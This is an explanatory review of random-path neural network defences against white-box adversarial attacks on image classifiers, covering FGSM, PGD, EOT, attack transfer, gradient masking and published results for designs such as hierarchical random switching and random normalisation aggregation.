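# Random network paths at inference as a defence against white-box attacks, and the accuracy fluctuation they cause

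## White-box attacks, transferred attacks and networks with several paths

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The network's first layer transforms the pixel values, each later layer transforms the output of the one before it, and the last layer gives a score for every class. Training sets the numbers inside the layers, called weights. In an ordinary network the weights stay the same after training, so the same picture always gets the same answer.

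A network that processes a picture the same way every time is easier to attack. An attacker with a copy of the weights can compute a barely visible change that makes the network misclassify a picture, and the change will work every time. Some researchers have therefore built networks that hold several interchangeable versions of their layers and choose a random path through them for each picture. An attacker who knows every weight may still not know which path the network will use for the altered picture. Researchers disagree about whether this makes attacks harder or only disrupts the methods they use to test for them. The randomness also means that the network may classify the same picture differently on different runs.

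### Adversarial examples and how attackers make them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows a picture of a bagel beside an altered copy that looks the same to a person but that a classifier labels as a piano.

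The limit usually applies to each pixel value separately. Digital images store the intensity of each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8. Some papers give this limit as about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, use 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The limit is based on the assumption that such a small change never alters what the picture shows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, acknowledge that real attackers need not respect the limit, but argue that a classifier that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too.

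Such small changes do so much damage partly because their effects add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a classifier that multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by ε·*m*·*n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With the limit ε fixed, the shift grows with the number of values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so changes of 8/255 can shift the total by about 96*m*. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though more complicated than one weighted sum, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

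To find the right direction for each value, the attacker borrows a tool from training. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the network's score for the correct class gets worse, and its gradient gives, for every input value, the rate at which the loss rises with that value. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

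x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its true class and θ the weights. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, so every value moves by the full limit at once. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both attack and training, takes smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh after each:

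xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the limit back to the limit. One PGD step of size ε from the same starting point is equivalent to FGSM.

An imaginary picture of two pixels, with values 120 and 80, shows what the repetition buys. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to the two pixels, and suppose the classifier correctly answers "cat" as long as the score 10 + d₁ − 2d₂ + 0.3d₂² is above zero. The loss is this score with its sign reversed. At the start its gradient is (−1, 2), so the attacker should lower the first pixel and raise the second. FGSM does so by the full 8 levels and fails. At (112, 88) the score is 10 − 8 − 16 + 19.2 = 5.2, because the squared term has bent it upwards again. PGD with steps of 2 levels succeeds on the fourth:

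| Step | Pixel values | Score | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120, 80 | 10 | first down, second up |
| 1 | 118, 82 | 5.2 | first down, second up |
| 2 | 116, 84 | 2.8 | both down |
| 3 | 114, 82 | 1.2 | first down, second up |
| 4 | 112, 84 | −1.2 | "cat" is no longer the answer |

A fifth step would take the first pixel to 110, outside the limit, and the projection would return it to 112.

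Papers usually give the number of steps after the attack's name. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for instance, reports results under PGD-20 and PGD-100. The default in *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, is 100 steps of 2/255. Carlini and colleagues advise against testing a defence with FGSM alone. They also suggest doubling the number of steps to check that the attack does not improve further.

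### White-box attacks, black-box attacks and transfer

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights, the architecture and a description of any defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides black-box attacks by what the system returns. If it returns a score for every class, the attacker can estimate the gradient from the scores. The attacker has to find the boundary between classes by trial and error when the system returns only the winning label. NIST considers black-box attacks more practical, and says white-box attacks are studied mainly for worst-case testing.

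An attacker can also make an adversarial example on a different network, whose weights are available, and try it on the target. The example transfers if it succeeds on a network or path other than the one the attacker made it on. In the two-pixel example, the attack ended with d₁ = −8 and d₂ = 4. The same change fools a second classifier with the score 10 + 2d₁ + d₂, because it lowers the score to −2. It does not fool a third, with the score 10 − d₁ − 2d₂, which stays at 10. The attack transfers only to the second classifier, even though both are as easy to attack as the first for someone who computes their gradients directly.

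### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues strictly define it, is the share it gets right under every change within the limit. Computing the exact figure is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it, so a reported robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named. Leaderboards usually use AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Each attack is run only on the images that the classifier still gets right after the earlier ones.

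The best-established way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples made during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the most harmful change δ within the limit. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the pictures the attack produces. On CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8 levels, their network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps, so the upper bound on its robustness fell as the attack improved.

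They also measured transfer on this network. Accuracy was 64.2% when the seven-step examples came from an independently trained copy, compared with 50.0% under the direct attack. The transferred attack lowered accuracy by 23.1 points, about three fifths of the 37.3-point drop from the direct attack. Examples from a copy trained only on unaltered pictures had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 86.0%. The architecture was the same in both cases, so how much transfers depends heavily on how the two networks were trained.

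Results have improved a good deal since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, all at the 8/255 limit. They average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the most robust reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. The best ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. Clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points lower than in ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. Adversarial training is also slow, because every training step runs an attack. Much of the appeal of randomness is the hope of getting some protection without the loss of accuracy or the slow training.

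### Paths, draws and other kinds of randomness

Suppose a network has three layers, A, B and C, with two versions of each (A1 and A2, B1 and B2, C1 and C2). A path is one complete route through the network, such as A1–B2–C1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and each is a working classifier. This requires B1, for example, to work with the output of both A1 and A2, so training has to switch between versions, or at least expose the later layers to all versions of the earlier ones.

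The network stores six layers, where eight separate networks would store 24, and answering on one path takes three layers of computation, as in an ordinary network. Storing fewer layers means that the paths share them. A1–B1–C1 shares two layers with three of the other paths, one layer with another three, and none with A2–B2–C2. The number of paths grows quickly with the number of versions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, put up to 30 versions in each of two blocks, which gives up to 900 paths.

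A draw is a network's random choice of path, or of any other random element, when it answers a query. A random-path network makes a new draw for each query. An attacker who runs PGD on A1–B1–C1 gets a picture that fools that path. If the next draw is A2–B1–C2, the attack succeeds only to the extent that it transfers to the new path.

Much of the available evidence comes from defences that randomise something other than the network's path. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) examines defences that alter the input, for instance by randomly cropping and rescaling the image before classification. Others randomly switch off some of the activations, the values that pass between layers, or add noise to them. A designer can also add noise to the weights, or have the network round its numbers to a randomly chosen number of bits. *Thwarting finite difference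 adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) describes a defence that leaves the network unchanged and randomises only its output, to disrupt black-box attackers who estimate gradients from small differences in the scores.

Findings about defences that drop activations or add noise apply to random paths with two reservations. Wang and colleagues point out that those defences produce variations on a single base network, which an attacker can use as a stand-in for all of them. A network with alternative layers has no base network, because all its paths have equal status. The second difference favours the attacker, who can use the weights to compute the gradient on every path and take the exact average if there are only eight paths. Noise has endless possible values, so the attacker can only average over a sample.

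### A new path, a fixed path or a vote

The owner of a network with eight paths can use it in three ways. The network can draw a new path for each query. The owner can choose one fixed path for all queries, which in effect gives an ordinary network. Or the network can run several paths on each picture and return the class that most of them predict.

Suppose an altered picture of a cat fools three of the eight paths and the other five still classify it correctly. If the network draws a new path at random for each query, it answers correctly on five queries in eight on average. A fixed path is always right or always wrong on this picture, depending on which path it is, and a vote over all eight is always right. If the picture fools five paths, the random network still answers correctly three times in eight on average, while the full vote is wrong every time. Even if the network reuses the outputs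 of shared layers, running all eight paths takes 14 layer computations, compared with three for a single path. A vote over three different paths, drawn afresh for each query, takes less computation than the full vote but is still random, and would be right about 71% of the time in the first case.

The same choice exists for other random defences. Randomized smoothing, which NIST regards as one of the defences that have held up, adds noise to many copies of a picture and returns the most frequent answer. According to *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), none of the random defences it covers lost robustness when made deterministic, which would mean that the random draw contributed nothing to their robustness.

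How the network is deployed also changes what robust accuracy measures. With a fixed path or a full vote, the network either classifies an attacked test picture correctly or does not. With random paths, it has some probability of classifying each attacked picture correctly, five eighths in the first case above, so two runs of the same test can give different totals. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers from their leaderboard partly for this reason, and partly because randomness makes standard attacks much less effective without necessarily making the classifier more robust.

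Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, "but not test-time randomness (only the distribution)". In the eight-path network, the attacker therefore knows all six layers and knows that each path has a one in eight chance, but not which path comes next. An attacker who did know would run PGD on that path, and the test would measure an ordinary network. Without that knowledge, the attacker's best option for a single query is to look for one change that fools as many paths as possible, and a change that fools six of the eight succeeds three times in four.

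Security engineers generally assume that the attacker knows how a system works, so the exclusion may seem to favour the defender. The same principle does allow a small secret, such as a password or an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret and that an attacker cannot extract it by sending queries. They accept randomness chosen afresh for each query. A fixed path is a much weaker secret, because anybody with the weights can compute how each of the eight paths would answer a few well-chosen pictures, compare the results with what the system returns, and rule out the paths that do not match. It is therefore safer to assume that a white-box attacker knows which path the owner has fixed.

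## The case for drawing a new path at every query

Defenders expect drawing a new path at every query to help in two ways. The network may process an adversarial image on a path where the attack fails, and the gradients an attacker needs to create that image vary from one run to the next.

### Why one change may not fool every path

Wang and colleagues observe that changing an image in a random direction hardly affects an ordinary network's scores, so an attacker has to compute the few directions that do. They also observe that networks with the same architecture are weak in different directions if training starts from different random weights, even when they are equally accurate. They conclude that an attack on a random network must find a weakness common to all its variants, which is strictly harder than attacking one fixed network.

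An attacker can do well by fooling most of the paths, without fooling all of them. Suppose an attacker could fool six of eight paths by making a separate change to the input for each. A single change used against all eight would fool all six if the same change works on each of them, and fewer if they need different changes. Randomness therefore helps only to the extent that the paths have different weaknesses.

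Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, made a similar argument from game theory. They treat defence as a contest in which each side picks a rule for choosing its moves at random:

min over π of max over ρ of E[ L(p, x + r, y) ]

Here π is the defender's rule for drawing a network p, ρ is the attacker's rule for drawing a change r, and L is the loss. The attacker knows π but not the draw. In games of this kind the best rule for both sides is in general a random one. A case with two paths shows why:

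| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | fooled | correct |
| Change 2 | correct | fooled |

A defender who always uses path A loses to change 1, and one who always uses path B loses to change 2. A defender who tosses a coin to choose the path loses half the time, whichever of the two changes the attacker makes. But if a third change fools both paths, the attacker will use it and the coin toss doesn't help. The defender cannot use game theory to determine whether such a change exists for real networks, or which networks to mix.

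Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*, describe the same effect as turning a white-box attack into a black-box one, because the network classifies the picture on a different path from the one attacked. With *n* versions of each of *L* layers, the two paths are the same with probability 1/*n*ᴸ, which quickly becomes negligible as *L* grows. The protection then depends on how much of the attack transfers. About three fifths transferred in the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, so a defender can reasonably hope for partial protection.

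An attacker can reduce the noise in the gradients with EOT, which averages over many draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), which concerns defences built on image-generating models, argues that even EOT is best understood as a transferred attack, because the attacker targets the average of all draws but a single draw classifies the result. In its measurements, EOT gradients matched the gradient of the final draw only slightly better than gradients from some other draw did. This supports the defenders, since an attacker who cannot know the draw can do no better than target the average, and the mismatch that remains is real protection. However, any protection that disappears once the attacker averages properly came only from noise in the gradients.

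### Switching off activations at random

Stochastic activation pruning, the design that Dhillon and colleagues proposed, has no alternative layers. It takes a network that is already trained and switches off some of its activations at random on every run. For each layer, the method turns the sizes of the activations into probabilities:

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|

It then draws *r* times from the layer with these probabilities, putting each activation back after it comes up. Activations that never come up become zero. An activation survives with probability qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, and the method divides each survivor by qⱼ, so that its average over many runs equals its original value. In a layer with four activations and four draws, the numbers are as follows:

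| Original value | Chance per draw | Chance of surviving | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 4.60 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 3.39 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 2.91 |

Large activations are usually kept, so the network still works without retraining. With more draws, nearly all activations are kept and the network behaves as it did before. As the number of draws falls, its output varies more and it makes more mistakes.

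Dhillon and colleagues found that pruning lowered a small network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.8% to 83.3%. Under FGSM with limits of 1, 2 and 4 levels, pruning raised accuracy by 12.2, 16.3 and 12.8 percentage points. The gain was larger under an attack that took many small steps and averaged ten gradients at each step. At 4 levels, that attack left the pruned network with 76.7% accuracy and the original network with 31.0%.

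But the same attack did more damage when they computed it on the original, unpruned network and then tried the pictures on the pruned one. Accuracy fell to 50.8%. They attributed this to the computation and noise involved in attacking the pruned network directly. A single gradient for 512 pictures took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors, so averaging a thousand of them would take about six hours. An attacker can avoid that computation if the unpruned network works as a stand-in. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, later used gradients from the unpruned network in an attack that reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0.1%.

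Dhillon and colleagues averaged the outputs of several runs when they tested activation pruning, so each answer did not come from a single fresh draw. They tried other kinds of randomness on the same network, such as adding noise to the weights or activations, but these did worse than no defence at most attack sizes. They could not explain why pruning did better. Dropout, which switches off activations with equal probability, also gave little protection. They suspected that training with dropout makes a network give much the same answer whichever activations are missing. If so, a random defence needs variants that differ more than pruned copies of one network do.

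### Switching between separately trained layers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Block Switching*, obtained such variants by training five networks from different random weights. They kept the lower part of each network as an interchangeable version and discarded the upper parts. They then added one new upper part and trained the whole network again while it switched at random between the lower parts. This second round took five passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, far fewer than the first.

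The resulting random-path network, with five paths, had a clean accuracy of 78.73%, compared with an average of 78.97% for the five original networks. The main test was the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which looks for the smallest change to a picture that makes a network give a wrong class of the attacker's choice. The attack succeeded on every picture against an ordinary network and on 93.3% against activation pruning. Against block switching, it succeeded on 22.2% with five paths and 12.1% with nine.

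These figures are close to one in five and one in nine, the rates to expect if each altered picture fooled just one path. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change might well produce such rates, since it stops as soon as it has barely fooled the network it is attacking. An attacker who knows all five paths could instead look for a change that fools most of them, which takes only five gradients per step. The only attacks in the paper are CW and FGSM. In work on a larger design, the same group used a stronger attack, a form of PGD with the CW loss, on a network with one switching block and five versions. It succeeded on 46.7% of pictures at a limit of 4/255, which allows changes of roughly the size that the CW attack made, and on 85.5% at 8/255.

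### Hierarchical random switching

The larger design, hierarchical random switching (HRS), has up to 900 paths. Wang and colleagues divide a network into blocks and give each block several versions with the same structure but different weights. At each query, a switch in every block picks one version at random, so the image passes through a complete network of the original size.

The designers train the network block by block, starting from the input. To get 30 versions of the first block, they train 30 complete networks from different random weights, then keep and freeze the first block of each. They then train 30 versions of the second block, one at a time, while the first block switches at random between its frozen versions. Each new version therefore has to work with all 30 versions below it. This takes 30 + 30 = 60 training runs, compared with 900 if every path were trained separately.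 In the finished network, the switching blocks use 30 times as much memory as they would in an ordinary network.

Wang and colleagues explain the protection by how much the input gradients vary. They computed the gradient many times on the same picture, measured its standard deviation at each input value, and averaged the results. They then compared this spread with the share of PGD attacks that failed, averaged over several limits on CIFAR-10:

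| Defence | Spread of gradients | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.2% |
| Activation pruning | 0.034 | 29.4% |
| Dropout (rate 0.7) | 0.519 | 32.6% |
| Random noise | 0.641 | 39.9% |
| HRS, 10 × 10 versions | 0.738 | 61.0% |
| HRS, 30 × 30 versions | 0.798 | 69.7% |

The two columns rise together, but not proportionally. Going from activation pruning to dropout multiplies the spread by 15 but stops only about three more attacks per hundred. Going from random noise to the smallest HRS network adds much less spread but stops 21 more per hundred. The shape of the variation probably matters too. For pruning, dropout and noise, the gradients at a given input value cluster around a single peak, so their average is still a good direction for the attacker. HRS gradients have no such clear peak, so their average may not be a good direction for attacking any of the paths.

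With perturbations limited to 8/255, PGD succeeded on 51.1% of images against HRS, and PGD with the CW loss on 54.5%. Both attacks succeeded every time against activation pruning, dropout and noise. HRS lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.48 points, from 79.17% to 78.69%. Adversarial training could match HRS under attack, but it lost about seven more points of clean accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also tried two attacks designed for random networks. The first, EOT with ten draws per step, raised the success rate only slightly. The second computed every gradient on a single path and left the final classification random. It worked less well against HRS than plain PGD, which draws a new path at every step. The equivalent attack on pruning, dropout and noise, which computes gradients with the randomness switched off, worked about as well as EOT. This difference supports their claim that HRS has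 no central network that an attacker can use in place of all the others.

There are reasons to be careful with these figures. The network was small, with four convolutional layers, and its clean accuracy of 79% was low even then. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% on the same pictures, so the "almost no loss of accuracy" is measured from a weak starting point. The attacks were also targeted, so they had to produce one particular wrong class. If the attacker wanted "truck" and the network classified the picture as "dog", the attack counted as a failure, though the network was wrong. An attacker who accepts any wrong class has an easier task.

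The strength of the attacks is also a concern. The EOT attack averaged ten draws out of 900 possible paths. Wang and colleagues saw no further gain from larger samples in a pilot test, but they also found that a network with heavy random noise looked insensitive to EOT, and warned that this does not show real resistance. Their PGD attack took 100 steps of size 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is more than three times the limit of 8/255, so every step would move each value to an edge of the permitted range, and the attack could not settle on values in between. It still defeated the other random defences completely, so the comparison between defences is more informative than the 51.1% figure.

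### The defence efficiency score

To compare defences that differ in both protection and accuracy, Wang and colleagues proposed a single number, the defence efficiency score:

DES = Δd / Δt

Δd is the increase in the share of attacks that fail, and Δt is the loss of clean accuracy. In practice, 0.002 (0.2 percentage points) is added to Δt because chance differences between training runs can bring the loss close to zero or below it. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, HRS had an average score of 35.4, compared with 7.4 for adversarial training, 6.2 for random noise and 0.8 for dropout.

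The score is a ratio, so it does not show how much protection a defence gives. A defence that stopped only 7% of attacks but did not reduce accuracy would score 7 / 0.2 = 35, about the same as HRS. Wang and colleagues therefore compare defences only where they stop a similar share of attacks.

The score is also very sensitive to the loss of accuracy when that loss is small. Suppose PGD always succeeds against the unprotected network. Stopping 48.9% of attacks for a loss of 0.48 points then gives a score of 72. If the loss were half a point larger, which could easily happen with a different training run, the score would be 41. Adversarial training stopped 56.6% of attacks in their test for a loss of 7.11 points. Another half point of loss would only lower its score from 7.7 to 7.2. Much of the gap between the two methods comes from dividing by a number close to zero. And since Δd depends on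 the attack, a better attack lowers a defence's score even if the defence is unchanged.

The score leaves out memory use, which *AdvMS* (2020) considers separately. The method trains several complete networks by adversarial training and picks one at random for each query. With five networks, the success rate of PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to about 25%, while clean accuracy fell by less than three points. Adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy by 15 points to achieve the same robustness. Most of the benefit came with the second network, and each further one added less. Since the networks share no layers, five of them take five times the memory of one.

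### Random precision

A network can also vary without storing extra weights. Rounding its numbers to 4 bits leaves 16 possible values for each, and rounding to 16 bits leaves 65,536, so the same weights give slightly different classifiers at different precisions. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) found in *Double-Win Quant* that attacks transfer poorly between the precisions of an adversarially trained network, so they pick the precision at random, both in training and for each query.

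*2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) applies the same random switching of precision to chips for small connected devices. An attacker can try a small set of precisions one by one, so a fair test has to average gradients over all of them. Dong and colleagues, comparing random precision with their own method, report that it reaches 53.96% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10.

### Random normalisation

That method, Random Normalization Aggregation (RNA), randomises the normalisation layers of a network. These layers keep the values inside a network in a steady range. They subtract a mean μ from each value *y*, divide by a standard deviation σ, and then rescale the result with two learned numbers, γ and β:

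z = γ · (y − μ) / σ + β

The types of normalisation differ in where μ and σ come from. Batch normalisation uses averages stored during training, which are the same for every picture. Instance normalisation calculates them from each picture, separately for each feature map (the output of one of the network's pattern detectors).

An attack can have different effects under batch normalisation and instance normalisation. Suppose a feature map has only two values, 1 and 3, and ignore the final rescaling. With a stored mean of 4 and a stored standard deviation of 2, batch normalisation gives −1.5 and −0.5. Instance normalisation uses the map's own mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1, and gives −1 and 1. If an attack raises both values by 1, the batch normalisation output changes to −1 and 0, but the instance normalisation output stays at −1 and 1 because the map's mean has also risen by 1. Other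 changes affect the instance normalisation output more, so a change that works under one type may do little under the other.

Dong and colleagues first trained separate networks that differed only in their type of normalisation. After adversarial training, accuracy was around 50% when they attacked a network directly and around 70% when the adversarial examples came from a network with another type. They also derived an upper limit on how well adversarial examples transfer between two such networks. The limit is lower when the networks' gradients point in less similar directions and when their losses change more smoothly with the input. Networks with batch and instance normalisation had dissimilar gradients and smooth losses, and the loss was smoothest with instance normalisation.

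RNA puts both types into a single network and chooses between them at random in every normalisation layer. Dong and colleagues used a version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with 20 such layers, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths. The chance that the attacker's path matches the network's is less than one in a million.

They also changed adversarial training to fit. For each batch of pictures, the procedure draws a path *a* and makes adversarial examples on it with ten steps of PGD. It then draws another path *p* and adjusts the weights so that *p* classifies those examples correctly:

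min over θ of E[ L(θ, p, x + δₐ, y) ]

Here δₐ is the change that the attack found on path *a*. Training thus uses transferred attacks, the kind the network should meet in use. These are weaker than direct attacks on *p*, and Dong and colleagues think this is why the network keeps more of its clean accuracy. In a test with variants of group normalisation, the new procedure raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 49.57% to 51.32%, so it accounts for only a small part of RNA's results.

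On CIFAR-10, RNA raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 81.84% to 84.29%, and its accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 from 52.16% to 60.69%. With 100 PGD steps, accuracy was still 59.94%. Under PGD-20, RNA also raised the accuracy of a larger network from 55.06% to 63.34%, and that of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 28.71% to 35.55%. On ImageNet at 4/255, RNA reached 54.61% under 50-step PGD, compared with 42.72% for random precision, the best of the other defences tested.

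Unlike HRS, RNA starts from an adversarially trained network, so it would keep some robustness even if an attacker defeated the randomness. It also improves both clean and robust accuracy, while most defences trade one for the other. But the attacks used to measure robust accuracy computed their gradients on a randomly drawn path and did not target the average over many paths. The network also scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack normally lowers accuracy further.

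### Why a million paths are not a million networks

The million paths of RNA are closer to one network with 20 switches than to a million separately trained networks. They all share the same convolution weights, which detect patterns. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and fewer than 20,000 belong to the normalisation layers, even with both types in place. Two random paths also make the same choice in ten of the 20 layers on average.

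The number of paths makes it very unlikely that the attacker hits the same path by luck. That chance was already only one in 900 in HRS, yet about half of the attacks succeeded, so nearly all of those successes must have been transfers from other paths. Wang and colleagues also compared networks with five versions in each block and one, two or three blocks, which gives 5, 25 or 125 paths. PGD with the CW loss at 8/255 succeeded on 85.5%, 81.2% and 65.9% of pictures, respectively. With 25 paths, the attack still worked on about four pictures in five, although the attacker meets the same path only 4% of the time.

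The number of gradients an attacker needs for a good average depends on how much the paths differ, and hardly at all on whether there are a thousand of them or a million, so adding paths does not necessarily make averaging harder. Similarly, an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small town, because its error depends on the size of the sample and on how much people disagree.

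Results from Dong and colleagues for different types of normalisation fit this explanation. They trained ResNet-18 with one type throughout or with a random choice between two, and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20:

| Normalisation | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|
| Batch only | 52.16% |
| Instance only | 42.76% |
| Random choice of batch or instance | 60.69% |
| Group only | 45.66% |
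| Layer only | 45.44% |
| Random choice of group or layer | 46.67% |

Group and layer normalisation both calculate their averages from the individual picture and differ only in how many feature maps they combine. Choosing between them at random gains about one point over using either alone, but the network still does worse than with plain batch normalisation. Batch and instance normalisation are much less alike, and choosing between them at random gains 8.5 points over the better of the two. Designers who use random paths as a defence should therefore look for paths that fail on different pictures before adding more paths.

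### Transformers and language models

All the designs so far use convolutional networks, but most recent AI systems are transformers, which split their input into pieces called tokens and repeatedly combine information from all of them. Some transformers already contain alternative routes. In a mixture-of-experts network, a layer has several versions, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each input to one or a few of them.

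In a mixture-of-experts network, the router normally chooses an expert based on the input, so an attacker with the weights can work out which expert will handle an image and can try to change the choice. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that the experts were the most vulnerable part of such networks. Ordinary adversarial training can leave some experts weak, and the network fails when the router picks one of them. Training the experts themselves to resist attacks gave higher accuracy under PGD than ordinary adversarial training. A random-path network will likewise sometimes draw a weak path, so every path needs some robustness of its own.

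*STRAP-ViT* (2026) comes closer to a random path. It defends image transformers against adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers rather than faint changes to the whole picture. The method looks for tokens that seem abnormal and applies one, two or three transformations to each, chosen and ordered at random. The randomness is meant to stop an attacker from using EOT to prepare a patch that survives the transformations. But three transformations allow only 15 sequences per token, so an attacker could try them all on a single token, though the number of combinations multiplies when a patch covers several.

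Random changes to the input alone have done badly on transformers. *DRIFT* (2025) tested several defences against attacks that include EOT. On the transformer DeiT-S, accuracy fell below 10% with BaRT, which applies random transformations to the picture, but stayed above 50% with DRIFT's own filters. *PDA* (2026), a defence for models that answer questions about pictures, randomises the wording of the question. It paraphrases the question, breaks it into smaller ones and combines the answers. This raised accuracy under PGD at a limit of 2/255, with almost no loss on unaltered pictures. None of these four works tests a transformer or a language model that picks a random path through interchangeable layers, so the evidence for random paths still comes from convolutional image classifiers.

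## The case that random paths mainly mislead the attacks used to test them

The robust accuracies reported for random-path networks depend on the attacks used to measure them, and researchers designed most of those attacks for networks that always give the same output for the same input. Critics argue that random defences work mostly by disrupting these attacks, and that much of the measured protection disappears once an attacker accounts for the randomness.

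### How randomness masks the gradient

Gradient masking means that a defence makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a network might first round every pixel value to one of a few levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker may still find adversarial examples by attacking a copy of the network without the rounding.

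Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly. The remaining two defences used forms of adversarial training.

Random defences mask the gradient by changing it from one draw to the next, but an attacker can recover the useful direction by averaging enough draws. Suppose that the gradient at one pixel value follows a bell curve across draws, with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 3. A gradient from a single draw then has the right sign about 63% of the time. The average of ten draws has the right sign 85% of the time, and the average of a hundred almost always does.

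### Averaging over draws

Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses this fact. The attacker wants to raise the average loss over all draws, and the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ L(θ, p, x, y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(θ, p, x, y) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(θ, pᵢ, x, y)

Here p is a randomly drawn path and p₁ to pₙ are the *n* paths that the attacker samples. Combined with PGD, each step of the attack goes as follows:

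1. Draw *n* paths at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the current picture on each path.
3. Average the *n* gradients.
4. Move every pixel value by α according to the sign of the average, and project the result back within the limit.

Each step uses new draws, so an attack of *k* steps with *n* draws per step takes *k* × *n* gradient computations. PGD-20 with ten draws per step needs 200 per picture, while plain PGD-20 needs 20.

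Some designers have counted this extra attack time as protection. Athalye and colleagues reject that argument, saying that a defence is no more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Their position makes sense for white-box tests, which are meant to find the worst case, and a tenfold increase is small for an attacker with a graphics processor.

### Early random defences under EOT

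The best-known test of EOT was on stochastic activation pruning, which switches off activations at random. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws per step and reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a limit of 0.015, or about 4 levels, and to 0% at 0.031. Accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten runs.

These numbers need a correction. Dhillon and colleagues had also averaged ten gradients per step when they tested their own defence, and they measured 76.7% at about 4 levels. A 2020 erratum by Dhillon and Carlini probably explains the difference. They found that Athalye and colleagues had attacked a flawed re-implementation, which weakened the defence, and that the original attack was not effective against the correct version. The later attack that did succeed took its gradients from the unpruned network.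 Activation pruning is therefore broken, but averaging alone was not enough to break it, and the attack needed a good stand-in for the random network.

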